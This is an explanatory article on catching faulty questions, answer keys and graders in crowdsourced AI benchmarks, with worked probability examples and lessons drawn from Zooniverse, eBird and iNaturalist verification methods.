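# Quality assurance for AI evaluations written by large pools of contributors

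## How a test question can be wrong, and what it does to a score

An AI benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. Its makers collect questions or tasks, give the same set to every model and publish the share each one gets right. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark more fully as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Benchmarks can steer a whole field. A 2012 result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, started the boom in neural networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes a growing role for benchmarks in regulatory frameworks.

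Each item in such a test consists of a question or task, an answer key (the answer that the benchmark counts as correct) and a grading rule. Many items also include a rationale, the contributor's written explanation of why the key is right. A grader decides whether a model's answer matches the key. The grader may be a person, a short program that compares strings of text, or another AI model. The score is the share of items on which the grader reports a match.

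Few organisations can write a broad test alone. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) counts 14,000 questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam that covers 57 fields, from chemistry to philosophy. Hiring a specialist for every field is expensive, so organisers often invite hundreds or thousands of contributors to submit questions in a set format. They also want new questions, because models learn from internet text that may already include published exam questions and their solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, presumes that this risk is lower for original questions written by experts. But when the pool is large, no organiser can personally vouch for the answer key to every question.

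### Kinds of faulty item

These invented items each have a different fault.

| Fault | Question | Key | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | What is 17 × 23? | 381 | The product is 391. |
| Two defensible answers | What comes next: 1, 2, 4, …? | 8 | 7 also fits, if each step grows by one. |
| Missing assumption | At what temperature does water boil? | 100 °C | The answer depends on the air pressure, which the question omits. |
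| Outdated fact | How many countries belong to NATO? | 30 | This was right in 2022, but Finland joined in April 2023. |
| Grader rejects an equivalent answer | What is 3 divided by 6? | 1/2 | A model answers 0.5, and the program accepts only "1/2". |

Questions written by experts go wrong in the same ways, but less visibly. Ansari and colleagues found a question in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, that asked for an energy without stating which of two common conventions to use, though the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. In PHYBench, another physics benchmark, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key had (√6/18)P. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program, which measures how far apart two expressions look, gave the model's answer zero.

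Graders can also misread what a model wrote. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) compared programs that grade MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products. Most take the last answer in a model's output, but two take the first. On identical outputs from one model, taking the last answer gave a score of 78.4%, while taking the first gave 68.9%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and gives a fuller classification of defects. It judges the problem, the answer and the rationale separately and lists 19 kinds of defect. A problem is valid if it is consistent, gives enough information to determine a solution, and leaves unstated only conventions that are standard in its field. An answer is valid if it is correct, including its units and format. A bad rationale does not affect the score,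 because graders look only at the final answer, but it can mislead a reviewer who trusts it.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Let r be the share of items with a wrong key. Let a be a model's accuracy on the sound items, and g the chance that it gives the wrong answer that a wrong key demands. The sound items make up 1 − r of the test and add (1 − r)a to the score. The others add rg. Hence:

**measured accuracy = (1 − r)a + rg**

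Suppose a test has 10,000 items and 6% of them have wrong keys (r). A model earns credit on 99% of the sound items (a) and 2% of the items with wrong keys (g). That is 9,306 of the 9,400 sound items and 12 of the other 600, so it scores 93.2%. It appears to have made 682 mistakes, but only 94 of them are on sound items. The other 588, about 86%, are errors in the benchmark's answer key.

The same wrong keys account for 11% of a weaker model's apparent mistakes at a = 50%, and for 38% at a = 90%. So an error rate that did little harm when a benchmark was new can cause most of the apparent mistakes once models have nearly solved it. Even a model that answers every sound item correctly would score only 94.1% here.

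Even with that ceiling, some of the remaining mistakes are the models' fault rather than the keys'. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* when they relabelled parts of fifteen benchmarks that researchers regarded as solved. They propose "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned so carefully that a model can score 100%, because only then does a missed item clearly count against the model.

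### When the ranking survives

Many readers of a benchmark care only about which model is better. If two models match wrong keys equally often, the rg terms cancel, and the measured gap is 1 − r times the true gap. With r = 6%, a lead of 99% to 97% shrinks from 2 points to 1.88, and the ranking stays the same.

On items with only two possible answers, the gap between two models' scores shrinks faster, because a model that gives the wrong answer is marked right when the key is also wrong. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives the expected gap as (2q − 1)ε, where ε is the true gap and q is the chance that a label is right, which must exceed one half. At q = 94%, the two-point lead shrinks to an expected 1.76 points. The formula assumes that label errors are independent of the models' errors. If label errors systematically favour the worse model, it can score higher than the better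 one.

Dorner and Hardt prove that the best way to find the better of two models on a fixed budget of labels, at least when the budget is large, is to buy one label each for many items rather than have several people independently judge each item. Three votes per item widen the expected gap between the models by a factor of at most 1.5, while three times as many items cut the random error by a factor of √3, about 1.73. The result does not carry over easily to expert exams, because it can fail where unlabelled items are expensive, and a hard exam question may cost more to write than to check. It also concerns only the ranking, and cheap labels still leave the scores themselves wrong.

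If the models match wrong keys at different rates, g₁ and g₂, the measured gap is (1 − r)(a₁ − a₂) + r(g₁ − g₂), and the second term can outweigh the first. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its makers had tuned it too closely to them. With those rates in the example above, the model with a true accuracy of 97% and g = 78% scores 95.9%, while the better model, with 99% and g = 38%, scores 95.3%.

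Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, corrected two image benchmarks and found the rankings unchanged, although larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often. Zhai and colleagues found that their repairs raised scores by roughly 8 to 12 points but left the models in the same order. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues more generally that rankings of image models hold even on a deliberately noisy dataset of web images, while absolute scores do not carry over between similar datasets.

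However, Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after a correction. On PHYBench, Ansari and colleagues saw GPT-5.6-Sol go from last of three models to first. The PHYBench reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because the corrected scores of the top two models differ by only a third of a point on 87 questions. The auditors also searched for faulty items only among those that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, and removing such items favours that model.

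Rankings seem fairly reliable when models' scores are far apart and faulty questions affect them all similarly. They are much less reliable for top models with close scores on an almost solved test. A stable ranking doesn't help a regulator who sets a threshold on the score itself, because faulty questions can still make that score wrong.

### Where organisers can check

The first chance to catch an error is at the submission form, which can require a rationale and a single answer in a fixed format. A program can reject entries that break these rules. Some forms add a difficulty filter, which accepts an item only if current AI models fail to give the answer in its key. These filters can also collect items with wrong keys, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found for image benchmarks. Someone other than the contributor then reviews the item, ideally by solving it before looking at the key. When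 the judges disagree, a fixed procedure, called adjudication, determines whether to keep, repair or drop the item.

After release, a benchmark can still be audited, meaning searched systematically for faulty items. Some items become faulty only when facts change, so no earlier check can catch them. Grader faults also tend to surface late, once real models have produced answers in forms that nobody foresaw. Truong and colleagues note that these faults take more work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' outputs as well as the question and key. Reuel and colleagues count maintenance as a separate stage in a benchmark's life and ask organisers to keep a channel open for users' complaints. A late correction may still leave the same error in other benchmarks, since Land and Bikel traced wrong keys that newer benchmarks had copied unchanged from older ones.

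### Measuring the checkers

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 items.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: sound** | 85 | 5 |
| **First reviewer: faulty** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 items, which sounds excellent. But each of them calls 90% of the items sound, so two people who handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Kappa measures the agreement beyond that level:

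**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If the second reviewer had passed every item unread, the two would still have agreed on 90 items, but kappa would have been exactly 0. Since most items in a benchmark are sound, raw agreement nearly always makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. Kappa can't detect a misconception that both reviewers share, because they agree perfectly and are both wrong. Organisers therefore sometimes mix in gold items, whose right answers they already know, to measure how accurate a reviewer is.

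Other checks flag items that may be faulty so that somebody can look at them. A check's precision is the share of the items it flags that are really faulty, and its recall is the share of all faulty items that it flags. If a test has 60 faulty items and a check flags 80 items, 48 of them faulty, its precision is 48/80, or 60%, and its recall is 48/60, or 80%. Reviewers waste time on sound items when precision is low, and faulty items stay in the benchmark when recall is low.

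Precision is easy to measure, since somebody reads the flagged items anyway. Recall requires knowing about the items that nobody flagged, and it can be sobering. Land and Bikel flag an item when stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match its key. Among their 200 strongest flags, 95% were wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were wrong or had no single best answer, against 3% of the unflagged. But there were over 18,000 unflagged items, and 3% of those is roughly 550, against some 700 caught. That puts recall at only a little over half. (An AI model supplied the verdicts behind these figures, so they are themselves approximate.)

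### Reading an error rate

A fault rate such as 6% depends first on what counts as a fault. Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 errors in ImageNet, or 1,428 if only images with an agreed correction are counted. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 of their 2,500 questions, so their fault rate is almost 28 percentage points higher if those questions are counted as faulty than if they are counted as sound.

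The error rate an audit finds also depends on which items the auditors read. Northcutt and colleagues' reviewers saw only images that a program had flagged, so their rate for the whole set is a lower bound. Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 of 308 apparent model errors to the questions or keys, 95 to graders and 19 to the models. The benchmarks were therefore at fault in 94% of these cases, but on four of the six benchmarks the experts looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by one strong model. Like the 86% in the example above, the figure describes that model's apparent failures and does not mean that 94% of the questions were bad. To estimate the share of faulty items in a benchmark, auditors need to draw items at random and check each one, flagged or not. With 200 random items and a true rate of 6%, the estimate would usually be within about three percentage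 points of the true rate.

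## Zooniverse: many volunteers label the same image

An organiser who cannot vouch for every contributor can put the same question to several of them and combine the answers. Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help researchers sort through images and other records, works this way. Its longest-running project, Galaxy Zoo, opened in July 2007 with pictures of nearly 900,000 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. By late November volunteers had cast more than 36 million votes, with about 39 different people classifying each galaxy, as Land, Slosar and colleagues reported in *Galaxy Zoo* (2008).

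### What the volunteers fill in

The first Galaxy Zoo had six buttons: elliptical galaxy, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, and star or "don't know". Galaxy Zoo 2 replaced them in 2009 with a decision tree of 11 questions and 37 possible answers. Volunteers first say whether the galaxy is smooth, has features or a disk, or is really a star or a flaw in the image. Those who pick "smooth" then say how round it is, while those who see a disk say whether it is edge-on, whether a bar crosses the centre, and how many spiral arms there are. Volunteers cannot choose which galaxy to classify. Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) published the share of votes for each answer in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, so astronomers can decide how much agreement to require.

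Snapshot Serengeti volunteers fill in a form instead of following a decision tree. The project has 225 automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park, which take up to three photographs whenever heat and motion trigger them. By 2013 they had produced 1.2 million such sets, but only about 323,000 contained animals, according to *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015). Volunteers pick the species from 48 options, count the animals, and note what they are doing and whether there are young. Beginners can narrow the list by features such as horn shape or coat pattern. The organisers left out an "I don't know" button because people had overused it in a trial. The species with the most votes becomes the combined answer even without a majority, so seven votes for wildebeest beat five for buffalo and three for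 topi.

### When an image stops circulating

Snapshot Serengeti retired an image, meaning that the site stopped showing it, as soon as one of these things happened:

- The first five volunteers all pressed "nothing here".
- Ten volunteers in total pressed "nothing here".
- Ten volunteers named the same species or combination of species.
- Volunteers had named a species 25 times without reaching such agreement.

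An image of a giraffe got ten identical votes. An image of a spotted hyena needed 14 votes, because two people saw a warthog, one a jackal and one a wildcat. An image of an impala went to 25 people. Five said impala, five Grant's gazelle and five dik-dik, while seven named other antelopes and three saw nothing. The published answer, impala, is correct, but it got no more votes than Grant's gazelle or dik-dik.

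Galaxy Zoo 2 had no rule of this kind, and its galaxies received a median of 44 classifications whether they were obvious or not. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021) estimated that collecting 40 classifications for each of their 314,000 galaxies would take about eight years. Partway through, they began asking for 40 only on the galaxies most useful for training an image model, and for at least five on the rest. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, collected at least 40 for each of their first 16,671 images, then used a model to reduce the number needed for the other 30,676. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues describe how nearly 10,000 volunteers spent a month labelling galaxies for the Euclid space telescope, and a model trained on the volunteers' answers produced the whole catalogue of 378,000.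 Such models learn to predict how volunteers would vote, so they will repeat any mistake that most volunteers make.

### Why several votes beat one, and when they don't

Suppose that five volunteers judge an image independently, and that each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- All five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410.
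- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205.

These add up to 0.942, so five people with a 20% error rate make a group with an error rate of about 6%.

The calculation is correct only if each volunteer has the same chance of being right on every image, regardless of what the others said. Real images differ in difficulty. Suppose volunteers are right 85% of the time on nine-tenths of the images, but only 35% of the time on the remaining tenth, where the animal resembles a more familiar one. Their average accuracy is still 80%. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote between two answers.

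| Chance that one volunteer is right | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every image | 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 85% on most images, 35% on a tenth | 80% | 87% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 40% on every image | 40% | 35% | 32% | 29% | 27% |

In the second row, extra votes correct errors on the ordinary images but reinforce them on the deceptive ones, so accuracy would level off at 90% with a very large crowd. In the third row, where most people are wrong, every additional vote lowers accuracy.

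The votes on Snapshot Serengeti look like the second row. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time. If that had held for every image, five votes would have given at least 97% accuracy. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) drew random samples from the real votes and found that five gave about 90%, ten about 95%, and twenty or more close to 98%. Mistakes cluster on hard images, so the project needed several times as many votes as it would have if every image were equally hard.

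Among Galaxy Zoo spirals on which more than 80% of votes agreed, Land and colleagues counted 18,471 anticlockwise and 17,100 clockwise, a gap far too wide for chance. The excess could have been real or due to volunteer bias, so the researchers put mirror images of about 91,000 galaxies on the site. Mirroring should have reversed a real excess, but volunteers still labelled more spirals anticlockwise, which pointed to bias. In a random subset, the galaxies that passed the 80% threshold both before and after mirroring split evenly, with 739 in each direction.

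Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, traced the extra votes to galaxies where it was unclear whether there were arms at all. Volunteers almost never disagreed about which way a spiral turned, but in these unclear cases those who did see arms were slightly more likely to call them anticlockwise, so more anticlockwise galaxies qualified as clear spirals. The excess persisted even among galaxies with unanimous votes, but disappeared when a program that ignored direction chose the spirals. The cause may lie in human vision or in the layout of the web page; nobody has established which. Flipping the pictures exposed the bias, which collecting more votes would not have done.

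Willett and colleagues had to correct for another shared error. Distant galaxies look small and faint, so everyone, including experts, misses their bars and spiral arms. The researchers estimated the missing features from nearby galaxies of the same true size and brightness.

### Giving some votes more weight

Galaxy Zoo 2 reduced the influence of people who voted almost at random. A volunteer's consistency on a question is the average of the vote share of the answer they chose and, for each answer they rejected, one minus its vote share. If three answers have 70%, 20% and 10% of the votes, choosing the most popular answer scores (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8, and choosing the least popular scores 0.4. The researchers gave less weight to volunteers whose consistency was low on average, then recalculated the vote shares and the scores. About 95% of volunteers kept full weight, and about 1% counted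 for less than a hundredth of a vote.

Land and colleagues had tried a similar scheme on the first Galaxy Zoo and found that it made no significant difference. They also warned that the scheme assumes the majority is always right and so may penalise unusually careful people.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a more discriminating method, which they devised for errors in patients' records. It estimates how often each person makes each kind of mistake, without needing to know any of the right answers:

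1. Give every image a provisional answer, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as true, and work out how often each volunteer gives each label when each answer is the true one.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they settle.

In this invented example, three volunteers sort 20 pictures of Grant's and Thomson's gazelles, which look alike.

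| Number of pictures | Ann | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grant's | Grant's | Grant's | Grant's |
| 4 | Grant's | Grant's | Thomson's | Grant's |
| 4 | Grant's | Thomson's | Grant's | Grant's |
| 2 | Grant's | Thomson's | Thomson's | Thomson's |
| 6 | Thomson's | Thomson's | Thomson's | Thomson's |

The majority vote gives 12 Grant's gazelles and 8 Thomson's. By that standard, Ben and Cal each miss a third of the Grant's but never mislabel a Thomson's. Ann finds every Grant's but mislabels a quarter of the Thomson's as Grant's.

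Now take the two pictures on which Ann stands alone. To score each answer, multiply how common it is by the chance that Ann, Ben and Cal would vote as they did if it were true:

- Grant's: 12/20 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.067
- Thomson's: 8/20 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 0.100

The probability of Grant's is therefore 0.067/(0.067 + 0.100), or 40%. This raises the estimates of Ann's reliability and of how often Ben and Cal miss Grant's. The probability rises to 60% in the second round and 72% in the third, and approaches 100% with further rounds. The method ends up with Ann's answer rather than the majority's because Ben and Cal often miss Grant's gazelles, so their votes are weak evidence that none is there.

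It can do this only because Ben and Cal usually miss different pictures. If they had learned the same wrong rule and always missed the same ones, they would never contradict each other. The method would start from their shared answer, rate both as perfect and count Ann's correct votes as mistakes. No one could detect the error from the votes alone.

### Gold items in Space Warps

Gold items supply the missing outside check. Space Warps, another Zooniverse project, searched for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or multiple images. The organisers expected roughly one in 5,000 pictures to contain one. They mixed two kinds of gold item into the 430,000 survey pictures: real pictures with a simulated lens added, and pictures that experts had already found to contain no lens (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, *Space Warps*,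 2015). Gold items made up 40% of the pictures a volunteer saw at first and 10% later. The site told volunteers immediately whether they had got each gold item right.

From these answers the project calculated two rates for each volunteer: how often they marked a lens that was there, and how often they passed an empty picture. Each vote on a survey picture then changed its odds of containing a lens:

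**new odds = old odds × (chance of this vote if there is a lens) / (chance of this vote if there is none)**

If volunteers mark 90% of the simulated lenses and 5% of the empty pictures as lenses, each of their "lens" votes multiplies the odds that a picture contains a lens by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Each picture starts with a 0.0002 probability of containing a lens. Four "lens" votes raise that probability just above 95%, the level at which the project listed a picture as a candidate. Four "no lens" votes instead lower it below one in ten million, the level at which the project retired a picture. Real volunteers were less accurate, and most pictures took about ten votes. Random clicking has no effect because it multiplies the odds by one. A volunteer who is reliably wrong is as useful as an expert, because the formula reverses their votes.

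With these weights, the first round recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses and rarely flagged empty pictures. When Marshall and colleagues reanalysed the votes with equal weights, recovery never reached 80%, and it stayed below 60% in a second round with harder gold items. But the organisers had chosen fairly visible simulated lenses, so they expected to miss more of the real ones.

Weighting also saves effort. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (Beck, Scarlata and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the old Galaxy Zoo 2 votes on whether a galaxy is smooth, with gold answers from professional astronomers. The method classified 226,124 galaxies almost five times as fast as the original project and agreed with the original labels on 95.7% of them. Those labels also came from crowd votes, so the result is better evidence of speed than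 of accuracy.

### How Snapshot Serengeti compared with experts

Snapshot Serengeti used unweighted votes, and its organisers tested them twice against experts with long experience of African wildlife. In 2015, Swanson and colleagues had experts label 4,149 randomly chosen image sets, and the volunteers' combined answers matched the experts' on 96.6% of the sets. Of the 142 mismatches, 65 were clearly the wrong species. In another 42, the volunteers had named only one of the two species present, and 30 were pictures that the experts couldn't identify either. One of those 30 showed a duiker, an antelope missing from the list of options.

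The 2016 comparison left out images in which volunteers had seen more than one species. On 3,829 random images, the volunteers' combined answer was right 97.9% of the time, or 98.6% excluding unidentifiable images. Individual experts were right 96.6% of the time. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the volunteers or called an image very difficult. Both scores may still be slightly too high, because a mistake shared by the expert and the volunteers could go unnoticed.

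The averages also hide large differences between species. These figures come from the 2015 comparison.

| Species | Images identified by experts | Crowd correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 888 | 99.7% |
| Wildebeest | 1,740 | 99.3% |
| Giraffe | 92 | 100% |
| Grant's gazelle | 67 | 82% |
| Topi | 20 | 75% |
| Jackal | 3 | 33% |

Wildebeest and zebra account for about 60% of identifications, so the overall score is a poor measure of accuracy on rare animals. The errors also had a pattern, with the crowd mistaking a Grant's gazelle for the more common Thomson's gazelle 11 times. In 2016 Swanson and colleagues added images of rare species and found that accuracy for civets, genets and striped hyenas remained low even with 30 votes per picture.

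Disagreement among the volunteers was a good warning sign. The researchers measured it with an index called evenness:

**evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln S**

Here S is the number of species that volunteers named, and each p is one species' share of the votes, excluding "nothing here" votes. The score is 0 when the votes are unanimous and 1 when they are split equally. The hyena described earlier scores 0.65 and the impala 0.95. The combined answers were right for 99.8% of images scoring below 0.5, 85% of those above 0.5, and 71% of those above 0.75.

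Evenness above 0.5 therefore has a precision of only 15% as a flag for faulty answers. Given the error rate in that sample, however, these figures imply that it catches over 95% of the wrong or unidentifiable images while sending about a third of all images to a reviewer. The share sent to a reviewer would be smaller in ordinary use, because the sample contained extra rare species. Volunteers who couldn't identify an animal also tended to press "nothing here", and the share of volunteers who pressed it was the best sign that experts wouldn't be able to identify the animal either.

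### From photographs to exam questions

Zooniverse's tasks are unusually well suited to repeated labeling because every volunteer sees all the evidence, chooses from answers on the screen, and votes in seconds. A question in an advanced exam may take a specialist an hour, and few specialists may be able to answer it. At an hour per solution, collecting five independent solutions to each question in a 2,500-question benchmark would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

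A retirement rule would reduce the number of solutions needed. Two solvers who are each right 80% of the time both find the right answer on 64% of questions, so an organiser who brings in three more only after a disagreement needs at most about 3.1 solutions per question on average. The risk is that the first two agree on a wrong answer.

That risk grows when the solvers work outside their own field. Many hard questions have an obvious wrong answer, and people without the necessary knowledge tend to choose it. This is the case in the third row of the table of majority votes, where a larger group does worse. Evenness stays low because the solvers agree. AI models that vote on an answer can share mistakes in the same way.

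Weighting is harder to transfer, because it needs a long record for each person. Space Warps volunteers saw an average of 29 gold items in the first round. A specialist who gets eight out of ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%, which is too wide a range to set a weight. The Dawid and Skene method also needs labels that mean the same thing on every item. It can measure how often a volunteer mistakes Grant's gazelles for Thomson's, but choosing B when the key is C doesn't help predict the next answer, because the letters stand for different answers in each question.

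Organisers can get around this by asking reviewers to label each question "sound" or "faulty". Gold items would then be questions with planted errors, though these would measure only how well reviewers catch those kinds of error. The form should also let reviewers report that a question has no single right answer. Snapshot Serengeti could treat uncertainty as wasted effort because nearly all its pictures had a correct label, but benchmark organisers need to know which questions lack one.

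All of these methods require something that a second person can examine, such as a photograph or an exam question. A bird that one person saw for two seconds can't be examined again, and projects that collect such sightings ask experts to review the unusual ones.

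## eBird and iNaturalist: checking one person's report

Like an exam question, a bird sighting is one person's claim, and the organiser has to decide whether to believe it. Two large projects decide in different ways. eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, accepts sightings without proof and has experts question the surprising ones. iNaturalist, which covers all wild plants, animals and fungi, asks for a photograph or sound recording with each record, and its users decide on the species together.

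### eBird's filter and its reviewers

An eBird contributor fills in a checklist with the place, the date, and a count for each species. A program compares every entry with a filter, which is a table of the highest count that local volunteers expect for each species at each time of year. In eBird's example filter, for Lubbock County, Texas, the program flags any report of more than 10 Chihuahuan ravens, or of more than 50 horned larks in June. The limit for the common raven is zero all year, so the program flags every report of one. The barn swallow's limit is zero only from November to February.

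When an entry goes over its limit, eBird immediately prompts the contributor for details. It advises contributors to count again, rule out similar species and describe what they saw, rather than lower the count or drop the bird. A note such as "seen well" is not enough. The entry stays out of public view until a volunteer reviewer for the region has looked at the notes, photographs or recordings. Reviewers can't change anybody's record, but a reviewer who has doubts can email the observer. In Vermont the observer has 14 days to answer, according to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*. If the reviewer remains unconvinced, the record becomes "unconfirmed". It stays on the observer's own list, but eBird leaves it out of the public maps and data.

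In *eBird Data* (2019), a birdwatcher describes one such query. Near sunset on 12 November 2019, the birdwatcher recorded 24 tufted titmice in northeast Illinois. The light was poor, but the birds had crests and mostly grey bodies. Titmice live in the area all year but usually move in small groups, so the count probably looked odd even though the species would not have. Three days later, the regional reviewer emailed to ask about the record.

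The blog post includes a photograph of cedar waxwings from the same day. Waxwings also have crests and often gather in large flocks, so the reported titmice may well have been waxwings. An observer in this position can send better evidence for the titmice, or change the entry to waxwings, which puts it back in the review queue. If the observer doesn't answer, the record would normally end up unconfirmed.

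If the birds were waxwings, the observer entered the wrong species, and the mistake was noticed because the count was implausible. Four waxwings entered as four titmice would probably have gone straight into the public database.

eBird has some defences against errors that look plausible. Volunteers can set a low limit for a common species that people often misidentify, so that a reviewer sees more of the reports. Whenever they revise a filter, eBird runs all the region's old records through it again, and an observer may get an email about a bird from years ago. Anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the past year can report a photograph that shows the wrong species, though this helps only when there is a photograph.

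A filter also misses errors in fields it doesn't check. Organisers of a breeding-bird atlas in Virginia needed to know whether birds were nesting, but eBird's filter did not check this. They wrote their own program to flag suspicious breeding codes, and people reviewed tens of thousands of records by hand each year (Wallace, *Data Guys*, 2018).

### How much evidence a surprising claim needs

eBird's reviewers want more evidence for the first record of a species than for a common bird out of season. The odds formula that Space Warps used for its volunteers' votes shows why. Suppose that 30% of reports of a common bird out of season are true, but only one in 1,000 reports of a species that is new to the region. Suppose also that a good written description is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a clear photograph 10,000 times as likely.

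| Report | Chance it is true before any evidence | With a description | With a clear photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bird out of season | 30% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| First record for the region | 0.1% | 2% | 91% |

A reviewer who rejects all first records that come with only a description will be right about 49 times in 50 and will reject a real sighting the other time. These mistakes are hard to count because nobody can go back and look at the bird. They may also distort the data. *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) warns that automatic rules can reject true sightings of species that are moving into new areas, which is among the changes ecologists most want to detect. Updating the filter often reduces this risk, and volunteers in some eBird regions do so weekly.

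### iNaturalist's two-thirds rule

An iNaturalist record needs a date, a location, and a photograph or sound recording of a wild organism. It starts with the status "Needs ID". Other users then propose names, often helped by software that suggests a species from the picture. The record becomes "Research Grade" when at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species, according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*. The observer's own identification counts, so one other person's agreement can be enough. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* (2026), note that anyone may identify records and that experts' identifications carry no extra weight.

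If *a* people agree on a species and *d* people name a different one, the rule is a/(a + d) > 2/3, or a > 2d. Suppose two users call a butterfly a painted lady and a third calls it a west coast lady. The share for painted lady is exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, so the record goes back to Needs ID. A third vote for painted lady restores it. If a second person then votes for west coast lady, painted lady needs five votes in total, and if a third person does, it needs seven.

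One objection is therefore enough to reopen a record that only two people have checked. But if both were wrong, the record needs five correct votes to reach Research Grade under the right name, unless one of the two withdraws their vote. In the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment*, a user complains about having to call in one identifier after another to outvote mistakes by people who left the site years ago.

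iNaturalist sends eligible Research Grade records to GBIF, a global database that many ecologists use, and updates them weekly. Later corrections therefore reach GBIF too, unlike the wrong answer keys that Land and Bikel found in newer benchmarks that had copied older ones.

The rule is weak because the two votes may not be independent. A critic in the forum thread *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?* points out that one click on the software's suggestion and one agreement are enough for Research Grade. The second person can see the first person's identification before voting, so both votes may come from the same software guess.

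### How often Research Grade is right

iNaturalist has tested itself several times by sending random records to experienced users. For the first test, iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* (2024), it drew 1,000 records, of which 534 were Research Grade, and about four people checked each one. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.5* (2025) used 10,000 records.

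Outside researchers have chosen harder material. In *Quantifying error in occurrence data* (2023), White, Soltis and colleagues took 500 Research Grade records from each of ten plant families in the southeastern United States and re-identified them with a standard regional guide. In *An assessment of data accuracy and best practice recommendations* (2022), McMullin and Allen examined lichens, some of which require a microscope or a chemical test to identify.

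| Research Grade records | Number | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, iNaturalist, January 2024 | 534 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| All groups, iNaturalist, December 2025 | about 5,500 | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Ten plant families, White and colleagues | about 5,000 | 84% | 1% | 14% |
| Lichens identifiable by eye, McMullin and Allen | 250 | 68% | 7% | 24% |
| Lichens needing a chemical test, McMullin and Allen | 199 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
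| Lichens needing a microscope, McMullin and Allen | 158 | 7% | 0% | 93% |

(The lichen figures are sums of the counts for each species. For lichens identifiable by eye, the article's own summary gives 59% right.)

Few records were clearly wrong. The checkers couldn't settle a much larger share, for differing reasons. In iNaturalist's 2025 test, no qualified person had reviewed most of the undecided records in time. iNaturalist considers many of them almost certainly right. Leaving out all the undecided records would put accuracy above 98%, but that is probably too high, since records without a qualified checker are likely to show obscure species. The checkers could also see the earlier identifications, which makes agreement more likely.

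For each of the lichens, at least two users had agreed on a name that depends on the spores or the chemistry, but the record held only an ordinary photograph, so more votes would not have helped. *A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations* describes the same problem with marine species, where 37% of 957 records could not be scored because the picture was poor or the species needs a DNA test.

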